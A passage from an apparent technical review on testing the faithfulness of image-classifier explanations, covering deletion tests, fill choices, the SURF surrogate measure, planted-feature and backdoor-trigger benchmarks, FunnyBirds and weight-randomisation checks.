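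Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD, fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus noise, so that the mask's border is harder to detect and leaks less information. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD alongside the standard tests because of this leak. ROAD suits scattered pixels better than concept masks, since filling a dog-sized hole this way would probably leave a smooth patch with a recognisable shape.

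### Forty ways to hide a region

Blücher and colleagues measured how much these choices affect comparisons between explanation methods. They combined five ways of filling the hidden regions, four superpixel counts and two ResNet-50s into 40 set-ups, and used each to rank the same heatmap methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Hiding the most important regions first, as the deletion test does, produced 17 different rankings, and hiding the least important first produced 23, so an author could choose a set-up that favours a new method. In one deletion test, Integrated Gradients came first of three methods when patches from random training images filled the gaps, and last when a diffusion model filled them.

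Using the difference between insertion and deletion scores reduced the number of rankings to seven. The remaining disagreements involved neighbours in the ranking and lower-ranked methods. This is a good reason to report the difference, but it shows only that the set-ups agree more closely, and they could still share an error.

Blücher and colleagues also hid regions at random and recorded how much of the original class's probability remained. The choice of fill affected the result most, with a spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the regions' shape. With simple fills, more probability remained when the regions were SAM masks. They generally treat a high remaining probability as a sign that the network can still use the visible parts, but they acknowledge that SAM's outlines may leak information. The probability would also stay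 high if the fill repainted the hidden object.

Their most reassuring result is that Shapley rankings keep most of their quality when one fill is used for scoring and another for testing. Shapley values reached 0.47 when both steps used an algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap, and 0.40 when scoring used the dataset's average colour instead, so matching the fills does give an advantage. Random rankings score 0, and the best method that didn't use Shapley values reached 0.35.

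The choice of fill may also explain EAC's contradictory results in the comparison with DSEG-LIME, where two similar tests replaced the removed regions differently. According to Kumar and Ahuja, the original tests hid pixels with grey for ACE, inpainting for MCD and layer masking for HU-MCD, so scores from those three papers aren't comparable.

### Painting in something plausible

Inpainting replaces a hidden region with something that fits its surroundings, such as grass where a dog stood. Diffusion models do this well, and in Blücher and colleagues' experiments they preserved more of the original class's probability than any other fill. But they take far more computation than a grey patch. They also did worse with SAM masks than with squares, because an object-shaped gap is harder to fill convincingly. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the inpainting model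 may paint another snout.

Averaging the network's output over many fills makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it multiplies the number of runs. It also requires deciding which fills count as plausible. They can either be chosen to suit the visible part of the photograph or be drawn at random regardless of it.

The wolf classifier that relied on snow shows why this matters. Suppose it outputs 1 if there is snow and 0 otherwise, and that snow appears in 90% of wolf photographs but only 10% of all photographs. For a wolf in snow, the average outputs are:

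| Visible regions | Fills that suit the visible part | Fills drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wolf only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Snow only | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf and snow | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the wolf | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the snow | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When the hidden part is filled to match the visible part, the wolf gets almost half the credit, although the classifier ignores it. The inpainting model paints snow around the visible wolf, and the classifier responds to the snow. Random fills assign credit correctly, but they produce pictures such as a wolf surrounded by pieces of a kitchen. When Blücher and colleagues filled gaps from random training images, real networks lost confidence faster than with their other fills, apparently because the old and new content conflicted. Fills that avoid crediting the wrong region therefore make the pictures less realistic.

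### Changing the network instead of the picture

Layer masking, the technique that HU-MCD adapts, hides part of an image without filling the gap with substitute pixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed it for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. It pads the edge of the visible region to prevent a sharp border. A ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy when random squares hid half of the image.

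Under layer masking, the logit for a single visible region is a poor guide to how much that region contributed to the logit for the intact photograph. In its final averaging step, a normal ResNet averages features over the entire grid, but layer masking averages only over the visible part. A tyre that fills 2% of a photograph normally supplies about 2% of the average, but it supplies the whole average when it is the only visible region.

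HU-MCD's version also lets some hidden content through. Its first layer receives a strip of real image up to three pixels wide around each mask. HU-MCD shrinks only the largest masks to compensate, so a smaller background mask can still reveal the outline of the object in front of it. Grobrügge and colleagues call the approach pragmatic and admit it has flaws.

Vision transformers offer a simpler solution, because a program can leave out the hidden patches. When Jain and colleagues did this, the skew towards unrelated classes disappeared, and the transformer's own LIME explanations did better than all the others in the deletion-type test. But the patches are 16 pixels wide, and a concept mask has to follow their edges. Along the dog's outline, the program must either leave some of the dog visible or remove some of the background. Each remaining patch also carries its position, so a network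 could in principle still detect a blocky outline. The method also can't be used on a ResNet.

Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked images, so that they are no longer unusual. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet on images with half the squares blacked out, which removed much of the bias and allowed the test to separate good explanations from random ones. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues also describe the shift in inputs as a major concern about tests that skip retraining.

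However, the retrained network is only a surrogate for the original. Retraining also doesn't stop masks from leaking information. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet trained with grey patches still seemed to use the outlines of sunglasses. Retraining can even teach the network to use the mask. Rong and colleagues imagine a task where a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right, which it could learn to do from the position of the hole alone.

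*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) builds masking into the classifier. One network selects which pixels to keep and replaces the rest with noise that matches the image's average and spread. A second network learns to classify both the masked and the complete image. Masked images are then normal inputs, which is an advantage when building a new classifier. But the first network receives the complete image and is trained to help the second, so it could learn to encode the class in the mask's shape.

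Sridhar and colleagues try to correct the outputs without retraining the network. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z for a masked image with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the result predicts the same class as the network did for the complete image. This is quick, and it often reduced the bias as much as or more than retraining. But the goal is questionable, because if the mask covers the tumour, the correct response to the visible pixels may be "healthy", while the training still rewards "tumour". MCal may therefore learn to undo some of the real effect of hiding a region along with the bias.

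### Should researchers give up deletion tests?

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests don't properly measure faithfulness, and they refuse to use them even for comparison. They say nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others. They also say networks can behave unpredictably on unrealistic inputs, so the outputs may have no meaningful relation to the features being tested. Averaging over realistic replacements for the hidden part would help, but it requires an accurate model of what images look like. Deleting concepts from a network's internal features has the same problem, since setting those features to zero may be as unnatural as putting a grey patch in a photograph.

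They also cite an attack in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. This matters most to an outside auditor who can only submit images, because the company under investigation could have prepared the classifier for those tests. For a network nobody has tampered with, the attack shows that such tests can fail, but not how often they do.

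A good reply to the general argument is that hiding a region is an intervention on the original network, so the output is what that network computes for the altered image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) counts this directness as a strength, but warns that fills such as solid colours create unrealistic tissue and misleading results. Formby and colleagues also accept that these methods show how changes in the input cause changes in the prediction, though they consider this evidence weaker than what their own classifier provides.

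Intact photographs can't always provide the same evidence, since they may never show the wolf without the snow. The objections are also more about what replaces the hidden part than about changing the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) use synthetic birds in *FunnyBirds*, so they can produce the same bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with a grey patch.

Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF, avoids masked images by comparing the network's outputs on intact images with outputs rebuilt from the concepts. But it requires concepts that are directions in the network's features, and EAC's are not. Comparing EAC's surrogate with the network would still involve masked images, because the surrogate takes coalitions of concepts as input and the network would have to process the same masked images.

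Giving up deletion tests would remove the most direct evidence available about concept masks. A single fill can't support a claim about the intact photograph, but researchers can repeat the test with fills that have different flaws. For the wolf, they could replace the snow with grey, with grass and with a patch from another photograph. As a control, they could put an equally large grey patch over a part of the image that shouldn't matter. If all three replacements lower the probability of "wolf" and the control patch doesn't, missingness bias is an unlikely explanation.

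## Comparing the explanation's outputs with the network's outputs

A second way to test an explanation is to rebuild the network's output from it and measure the error. If an explanation lists how much each concept in a photograph contributes, the contributions should add up to roughly the network's logits. SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), which Kumar and Ahuja prefer to deletion tests, does this for concepts that are directions in the network's features. For a surrogate that uses concept masks, the test must instead compare the surrogate's outputs with the network's on masked images.

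### Adding up the concepts

SURF starts from the network's final layer, where the logit of class i is wᵢ · h + bᵢ. The weight vector wᵢ has a length, ‖wᵢ‖, and a direction, vᵢ, so the logit is also

yᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ (vᵢ · h) + bᵢ

This already looks like an explanation with one concept. The product vᵢ · h measures how strongly the concept is present, and ‖wᵢ‖ is its importance. Explanation methods offer several concepts for each class, so SURF's surrogate adds them up in the same way:

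ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ + bᵢ

Here cᵢₖ is the strength of concept k of class i in the photograph, and αᵢₖ is its importance. The explanation method supplies both, so SURF has no parameters to train. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be this simple because it represents the arithmetic a person would do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction. If computing the logits from the concepts required a large trained model, a person looking at the concepts would still not know how the network reached its answer.

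SURF then measures two errors on a set of test photographs:

logit error = average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all photographs and classes

probability error = average of ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ| over all photographs

The probability error is 0 when the surrogate's probabilities match the network's exactly and 1 when the two put all their probability on different classes. The logit error can overstate a mismatch, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

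Both errors include the logits for every class. If they included only the "husky" logit, a surrogate that matched the network on that logit would have zero error even if it gave "wolf" a higher logit.

### Testing the measures

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three artificial explanations whose order of quality is known. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of photographs in 101 classes. The first explanation, which is perfect, uses the final layer's directions, with their lengths as importances. The second keeps the directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third makes the directions random too.

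They compared SURF with two earlier measures, which came with the concept-finding methods ICE and ConceptSHAP. Both rebuild the feature vector from the concept strengths and pass it through the network's final layer. ICE uses whatever reconstruction the explanation method provides, while ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network with about a million parameters. Neither uses the importances. The table gives the probability error of each surrogate, averaged over ten runs:

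| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure can't detect random importances, which is a serious defect because the importances are meant to show the user which concepts mattered. ConceptSHAP's measure can't detect them either, and it rates the fully random explanation far above the perfect one.

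The ConceptSHAP result probably reflects bad training. Its small network could have reproduced the perfect explanation exactly, because it only had to learn one vector u for which wᵢ · u = ‖wᵢ‖ in all 101 classes, and a space of 2,048 features normally contains many such vectors. Better training settings might have given a better score. This dependence on training still counts against the measure, since an evaluator can't easily tell a bad explanation from a badly trained surrogate.

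SURF's own score of 0.000 was guaranteed, because the perfect explanation is SURF's formula with the network's weights filled in. The informative result is the rise to 0.862 when the importances are random. Even then, the surrogate picked the same top class as the network for 97.5% of the photographs, so checking only the top class would have missed almost all of the damage. The top class probably survives because a positive importance can't change the sign of a logit, so the network's top class stays on top if it is the only one with a clearly positive logit.

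Checking only the size of the true class's logit can also mislead. Kumar and Ahuja trained ConceptSHAP's surrogate in two ways. On the perfect explanation, the version with the smaller relative error for the true class (1.27 against 2.15) had the larger average error over all classes (1.97 against 0.54).

### The right class with the wrong probabilities

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven real methods, with the same ResNet-50 and five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder learned 505 concepts for all classes together, which matches the total for the others. The last row repeats the fully random explanation for comparison:

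| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.37 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.15 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.07 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.00 |
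| Fully random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

HU-MCD, the only method here that uses SAM masks, agrees with the network's top class almost every time, but its probability error is 0.384. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the network gives "piano" a logit of 3.6 and each of the 100 other classes −3.2. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.90 for "piano" and 0.001 for each of the others. A surrogate that gives "piano" the same logit but the others −1.1 still ranks "piano" first by a wide margin. Its probability for "piano" is only 0.52, though, because the small increases in the other 100 probabilities add up. The probability error is 0.38 and the logit error is 2.1, both close to HU-MCD's.

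An error of 0.384 therefore means that, for an average photograph, 38% of the surrogate's probability would have to move to other classes to match the network, not that 38% of the predictions are wrong. The practical maximum on this network is also below 1. A surrogate that gave all 101 classes the same probability would score 0.89 in the piano example, which is about the same as the fully random explanation in the experiment, and CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO do no better than that.

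In MCD and HU-MCD, the contributions add up exactly to the logit only if they include the leftover part of the feature vector. Kumar and Ahuja set the leftover to zero because a user can't interpret it, so the error in each logit is the leftover's contribution. SURF therefore measures the effect of omitting the leftover, which an exact sum can hide.

The low rank correlations probably matter less than they seem to. They compare the order of all 101 classes, and the network was trained with label smoothing, which rewards it for spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes. The order of "lobster" and "stapler" for a photograph of a piano may therefore be close to noise, so it matters little if an explanation fails to reproduce it.

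On two other networks, the measures ranked the methods differently. On a VGG11, the sparse autoencoder had by far the lowest logit error, 0.47 compared with 3.58 for ICE, but it matched the network's top class for only 62% of the photographs, compared with 94% for ICE. On an InceptionV3, the autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.226, but it matched the top class only 72% of the time, compared with 89% for MCD. HU-MCD was left out of both tests because it requires changes to the network's architecture.

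For a network that estimates people's ages, the logit error is measured in years. The sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimate differed from the true age by 5.14 years.

### How fair is the benchmark?

SURF rebuilds 101 logits for each photograph, and for most of the methods, 100 of them use concepts learned from other classes. For example, HU-MCD finds the concepts for "piano" in photographs of pianos, but SURF also applies them to photographs of lobsters. Kumar and Ahuja themselves give this mismatch as a main reason for the poor scores. It also gives the sparse autoencoder an advantage, because that method learns from all classes at once.

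The demand is reasonable if the explanation should show why the network preferred "piano" to "organ", because that depends on both logits, but less so if someone only wants to know which concepts raised the "piano" logit. The benchmark doesn't give a separate logit error for the predicted class, so we can't tell how much of HU-MCD's 0.384 would matter to that person.

SURF also assumes that a concept's strength times its importance is its contribution to the logit. That is correct for MCD and HU-MCD in this benchmark, where the importances come from the final layer's weights. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the output a concept accounts for, and these needn't add up to a logit. This could explain why CRAFT finds the right top class in 90.6% of cases but has almost the same probability error as a random explanation. ICE shows a similar pattern, with 98.9%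 agreement and a logit error slightly worse than random. Multiplying all of a method's importances by one fitted constant would show how much of the error comes only from scale. Kumar and Ahuja could reply that users don't know this constant either, so they can't calculate the output from the importances, though users who only want to rank the concepts don't need it.

SURF is also limited to the final layer, where the calculation is linear and already known to anyone with access to the weights. Extending it to earlier layers is future work. SURF can't show whether a concept that looks like "wheels" responds to wheels or to the road beneath them. For example, the perfect explanation explains "piano" by the strength of the network's piano direction, which has no error, but the viewer learns nothing from it. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a study of how understandable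 the concepts are.

SURF's benchmark also doesn't match how HU-MCD explains an image. SURF splits the feature vector of the whole photograph into HU-MCD's concepts, while HU-MCD scores each SAM segment separately. The benchmark therefore tests whether the concepts cover the network's features, not the segment scores that a user would see.

Kumar and Ahuja also varied the number of concepts. MCD and HU-MCD were the only methods that improved steadily as the number grew, until both levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with more. This qualifies Grobrügge and colleagues' claim, based on insertion and deletion, that HU-MCD is more faithful. One possible reason is that MCD learns its concepts from the grid cells whose average is the photograph's feature vector, while HU-MCD learns from segments that the network processed in isolation. With enough concepts,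 MCD's concepts may fit the whole photograph better. HU-MCD could still be the better choice when an explanation has to be short enough to read.

### Fidelity to which model?

A surrogate's measured error depends on whether its outputs are compared with the true labels or with the network's outputs. ConceptSHAP's measure counts how often the surrogate picks the true label, so a surrogate scores higher for being right where the network is wrong, even though a faithful surrogate would make the same mistake.

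Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how far the two goals can diverge, using networks that predict numbers from tables of data. The paper defines a linearity score, which is the R² between a network f and its best linear imitation g:

λ = 1 − average of (f(x) − g(x))² / variance of f(x)

An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average. On medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate matched the network closely, with a fidelity of 0.92, but it predicted the actual costs poorly. Its R² against the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs.

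The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 is suspiciously large, however. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same data, most of the network's remaining error would be linear, and adding a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. More likely, the fits used different data or the surrogate was not quite the best fit. The distinction between the two kinds of fidelity doesn't depend on the exact figures.

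A second experiment shows the same thing without this problem. Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in middle-income areas of California and tested it both there and in richer areas. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both, but it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richer ones. Fidelity did not reflect this reversal because it measures only how closely the surrogate imitates the network.

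A surrogate may also imitate a model other than the classifier the user cares about. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) report an R² of 0.85 for a surrogate that imitates MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical images. They used 40 photographs of the retina and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. MedSAM marked each concept and gave it a response score. They then divided each image into about seven superpixels, blacked out 50 combinations of them, and recorded how MedSAM's scores changed. Their surrogate, XGBoost, adds up many small decision trees to predict the change in a concept's score from the list of visible superpixels.

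This surrogate approximates MedSAM's response to a concept. Mollapour and colleagues make clear that the experiment includes no diagnostic classifier. An R² of 0.85 means that the surrogate predicts fairly well how MedSAM's score for "optic disc" changes when part of the image is blacked out. The R² would be the same even if a diagnostic network ignored the optic disc.

The 0.85 may also be too high as an estimate of fidelity to MedSAM. Linear surrogates reached only 0.53 to 0.65 on the same responses. XGBoost may have done better because the superpixels' effects depend on one another, but it is also flexible enough to partly memorise 50 examples. The paper's definition of fidelity doesn't require the surrogate to predict combinations it hasn't seen. In a separate experiment on one image with altered contrast and simulated blinking, the researchers split the combinations into training and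 test sets. R² for the optic disc was sometimes negative, which means the surrogate did worse than predicting the average. Seven superpixels have only 128 combinations, so the researchers could have run MedSAM on all of them instead of using a surrogate.

The results also show that fidelity and faithfulness can be only loosely connected. Mollapour and colleagues tested a vision-language model on the same concepts and measured faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly they masked a concept's region and how much the response changed. For blood vessels in one dataset, that correlation was 0.59, although the surrogate's R² was only 0.06 under one way of weighting the samples.

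### A test for surrogates of a single image

EAC's surrogate imitates the right model, the target network, but only on masked versions of one photograph. A suitable test would have three steps:

1. Sample coalitions of the masks, run the network on each, and set some of them aside before fitting the surrogate.
2. Compare the surrogate's outputs with the network's on the coalitions set aside.
3. Calculate Shapley values from the surrogate and from the network, and compare the two rankings and the sizes of the scores.

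Testing the surrogate on held-out coalitions matters because a model with many parameters can fit its training data by chance. If the network's outputs were noise, a linear model of 150 regions fitted to 300 coalitions would still have an R² of about 0.5 on those 300. On new coalitions, it would do no better than guessing the average.

The held-out sample should contain equal numbers of each coalition size. *ShapleyOG* (2026), a paper on estimating Shapley values, describes the common practice of favouring very small and very large coalitions. A test sample drawn that way would contain few half-visible photographs, and the surrogate could be badly wrong on those. It is better to report the error for each size separately. With equal numbers of each size, the average errors also limit how wrong each Shapley value can be, by the argument given earlier for PIE.

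The last step is necessary because a surrogate can have accurate scores but inaccurate outputs, or the reverse. In the example of the dog's head and body, the KernelSHAP line has exactly the right Shapley values, but its R² over the four coalitions is only 0.43. Now suppose revealing a dog adds 0.90 to the probability, a leash 0.04 and a wall 0.02, regardless of what else is visible. A surrogate that swapped the values for the leash and the wall would have an R² of 0.999 but rank them in the wrong order.

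The network's own Shapley values need to be accurate enough to serve as a reference. With ten masks, 1,024 runs of the network give exact values and would take less than a minute per photograph at the speeds estimated earlier. With more masks, a program can estimate the network's values twice from independent samples. The agreement between the two estimates shows how closely a perfect surrogate could match the network. Without this comparison, random changes in the order of a few dozen unimportant masks could look like a fault in the surrogate.

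### Who has run it?

Researchers in other fields already run parts of this test. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physics equations, checks its linear surrogate on 10,000 randomly sampled coalitions and correlates its Shapley values with reference values. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) reports R² separately for training and test coalitions, and compares its scores with exact Shapley values where it can enumerate every coalition. In one of its experiments, which compared two surrogate designs of similar size, the design with the better test R² also recovered the Shapley values better. This is some evidence that a good result on the second step makes a good result on the third more likely, though the examples above show that it doesn't guarantee one.

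*SurrogateSHAP* (2026) estimates how much each contributor's data improved an image generator, which would normally require retraining the generator for every subset of contributors. It uses a substitute for retraining that takes less compute, and compares the two methods on 100 subsets. For one measure of image quality, their results had an R² of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.94. These figures measure agreement on the outputs for each subset, not on the contributors' final scores.

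*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses up to 150 superpixels per image, calculates how well LIME's linear model fits each photograph, and takes this fit into account when interpreting the resulting map. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) also uses R² to judge LIME, and treats an explanation with a value near zero as unreliable. It finds that the choice of regions affects LIME's consistency more than any other setting, and that regions following a document's layout make the surrogate easier to fit, partly because there are often fewer of them. SAM masks might help in the same way, but photographs differ enough from documents that this would need testing.

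Nobody appears to have published the full test for SAM masks. Both Sun et al. and Zaval and Ozer judged their surrogates only by insertion and deletion. *AttributionLab* (2023) evaluated LIME with SAM segments, but on a network designed to rely on known parts of the image, which is a different kind of test.

Even a perfect result would not solve the problem of the baseline fill. Kong and colleagues found that their ultrasound classifier gave an all-black image a 96% probability of being benign, so Shapley values for "benign" would start from 96% before any mask was visible.

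The first half of the test would require almost no extra computation for EAC, because PIE already runs the network on a sample of coalitions for every photograph. For each explanation, a program could fit the surrogate to four-fifths of these coalitions and measure its error in predicting the network's outputs on the rest. It could then show that error next to the highlighted masks.

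## Tests on models whose reliance is known in advance

Comparing outputs can show that a surrogate agrees with the network, but not that an explanation identifies the feature the network relies on, because for an ordinary network that feature isn't independently known. Researchers can make it known by adding a feature, such as a coloured patch, to the training images of one class so that the network learns to use it. They then check whether an explanation method identifies the patch. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier, trained on photographs with snow behind every wolf, was an early example.

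### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

Adding a patch to the training images doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, a link in the data between the label and an irrelevant feature, from a shortcut, which exists only if the model bases its decisions on that link. If the animals are easy to tell apart, the network may ignore the patch, and an explanation that left it out would then be correct.

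Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore measure the reliance before they test any explanation. They take images that lack the feature and that the network doesn't assign to the linked class j, and add the feature to them. The spurious score is the share that switch to class j:

score = P(network predicts j with the feature added | it predicted another class without it)

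A network counts as relying on the feature if its score is above 0.85, and as "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature. The normal network is needed to detect false alarms, since a good method should give the patch no importance when the network ignores it.

### EAC and the backdoors

A backdoor is an extreme kind of planted feature. An attacker trains the network to predict a chosen class whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, Sun and colleagues used EAC to remove triggers from images. They attacked a ResNet-18 that sorts the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. One attack, BadNet, stamps the trigger on training images and gives them the wrong label. The other, TrojanNN, designs a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons and then retrains the network. For 250 images with a trigger,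 Sun and colleagues removed the three regions that each method ranked highest and recorded how often the attack still succeeded:

| Method that ranked the regions | BadNet | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|
| None (nothing removed) | 99% | 99% |
| EAC | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Hiding one region at a time | 47.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepLIFT | 54.2% | 9.4% |
| LIME | 57.4% | 11.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 91.0% | 65.0% |

EAC's lead is very large for BadNet. For TrojanNN, most of the other methods also stopped about nine attacks in ten.

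The result doesn't establish that EAC identified the trigger. Sun and colleagues don't report where they placed it, whether SAM gave it its own mask, or how often that mask ranked first. SAM could plausibly have found it, because if the trigger was 3 by 3 pixels, a common size for BadNet, SAM would enlarge it to 96 by 96 and about nine of its grid points would land on it. But the attack also fails if any of the three removed masks covers the trigger. SAM may return only a few masks for such a tiny picture, and removing the background, the animal and one more region could leave almost nothing. Removing three random SAM masks as a control would have been useful, as would reporting how many pixels each method removed and whether the network went back to the correct class.

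The experiment was also an easy test of EAC's surrogate. A working trigger makes the attacker's class almost certain whatever else is visible, and a linear PIE surrogate can represent this by adding one large constant to that class's logit when the trigger's mask is visible. The result is therefore evidence that the surrogate preserves a single overwhelming effect, but not that it ranks masks correctly when their effects are moderate or depend on each other.

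*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a better way to score such an experiment. The researcher still has the clean copy of each image, so the benchmark replaces the highlighted pixels with those from the clean copy instead of greying them out. If the explanation has found the trigger, the result is the clean photograph, which avoids unnatural fills. To apply the test to EAC, a researcher could restore only the pixels in the top mask and record the mask's size, so that a mask covering half the picture would get less credit than one covering only the trigger.

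### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted three features in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They tested four gradient-based heatmap methods, a method called TCAV that measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept defined by example images, and a method that ranks training images by their influence. None of these used segments. To judge a heatmap, they measured its structural similarity to an ideal map that marks only the planted feature. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. These are the results for dog photographs with a tag:

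| Heatmap method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps mark the tag almost as strongly when the network doesn't use it (right column) as when it does (left column), so the left column alone isn't enough to show that they work well. The difference was larger for the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 and 0.46. No heatmap method reliably detected the blur, and TCAV missed it too. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it could detect the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested for them explicitly.

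Methods that hide regions may produce fewer false alarms. If a network ignores the tag, hiding it should barely change the output, so its mask should get a Shapley value near zero, unless the baseline fill disturbs the network. Repeating the experiment with SAM masks would test this. The closest existing test may be *AttributionLab*'s test of LIME with SAM segments.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested can confirm a visible feature that someone already suspects, but can't be trusted to reveal an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown features. Concept-mask explanations depend heavily on which photographs the auditor examines. If no photograph contains a hospital tag, no mask will either, and the explanations can't reveal that the network would respond to one.

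More recent tests go beyond features that a model either uses fully or not at all. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants a patch in the CIFAR-10 training data at rates from 0% to 95%. Its method traces a prediction back to pixels in influential training images, and the share of attribution on the patch rises as the patch becomes more common. This is more demanding than a backdoor test because the scores have to rise as the shortcut becomes more useful. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) introduces a test that accepts or rejects a suspected shortcut for a whole dataset, even if people can't see the cue. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tests whether acting on the regions its maps mark as shortcuts changes the performance of an already trained network. None of the three papers assigns scores to SAM masks.

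### Birds with removable parts

A test with a planted tag has only one right answer, but explanations usually rank many regions, so a fuller test needs the importance of each. Hesse and colleagues built FunnyBirds for this purpose in 2023, a dataset of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. The researchers remove a part by rendering the bird without it, and they trained the networks on birds with missing parts so that such images would not be unusual to them.

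They removed each part on its own and measured how far the logit of the correct species fell. They then calculated the rank correlation ρ between these drops and the importance an explanation gave to the parts. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, averaged over the test images, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including LIME but no method that used SAM. All were weak on this measure. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably rank them. LIME was about as good as Integrated Gradients at finding the important parts, but its importance scores were not meaningful.

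Part of this weakness may come from the test, because removing one part at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other. Suppose a network's output is 0.9 if the beak or the tail is visible, plus 0.1 if the wings are, while the eyes and feet make no difference:

| Part | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0 | 0.45 |
| Tail | 0 | 0.45 |
| Wings | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 |
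| Feet | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero, so a method that returned perfect Shapley values would score 0.5, no better than chance. This kind of redundancy is likely in FunnyBirds, which has 2,592 possible combinations of parts and only 50 species, so four parts will usually identify a species without the fifth. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks need not do.

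The dataset could support a much better test of EAC. Five parts have only 32 combinations, so a researcher could render them all and calculate exact Shapley values for the network without any baseline fill. Comparing these with Shapley values calculated using grey patches would measure the error from the fill, and comparing the grey-patch values with the surrogate's would measure the error from the surrogate. SAM would also have to find the parts, which might be hard for something as small as an eye.

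### Scrambling the network's weights

In a simpler check, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and explain the same photograph again. If the explanation hardly changes, it reflects the photograph and not what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced this check. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), it showed that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM are largely independent of the network's weights. Kumar and Ahuja did the reverse to test their measure, keeping the network and randomising the explanations.

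*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) explains that a method can fail because it has prior knowledge built in, such as edge detection. A method based on SAM has a lot of this knowledge, because its outlines don't depend on the classifier. Any mask that ranks first will therefore look like a sensible explanation. Large objects may keep ranking first, because hiding more pixels tends to change the output of any network more.

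A cut-out also doesn't show how small the scores are. In a scrambled network with 1,000 classes, the Shapley values might add up to 0.001 instead of 0.95, but the highlighted dog would look the same.

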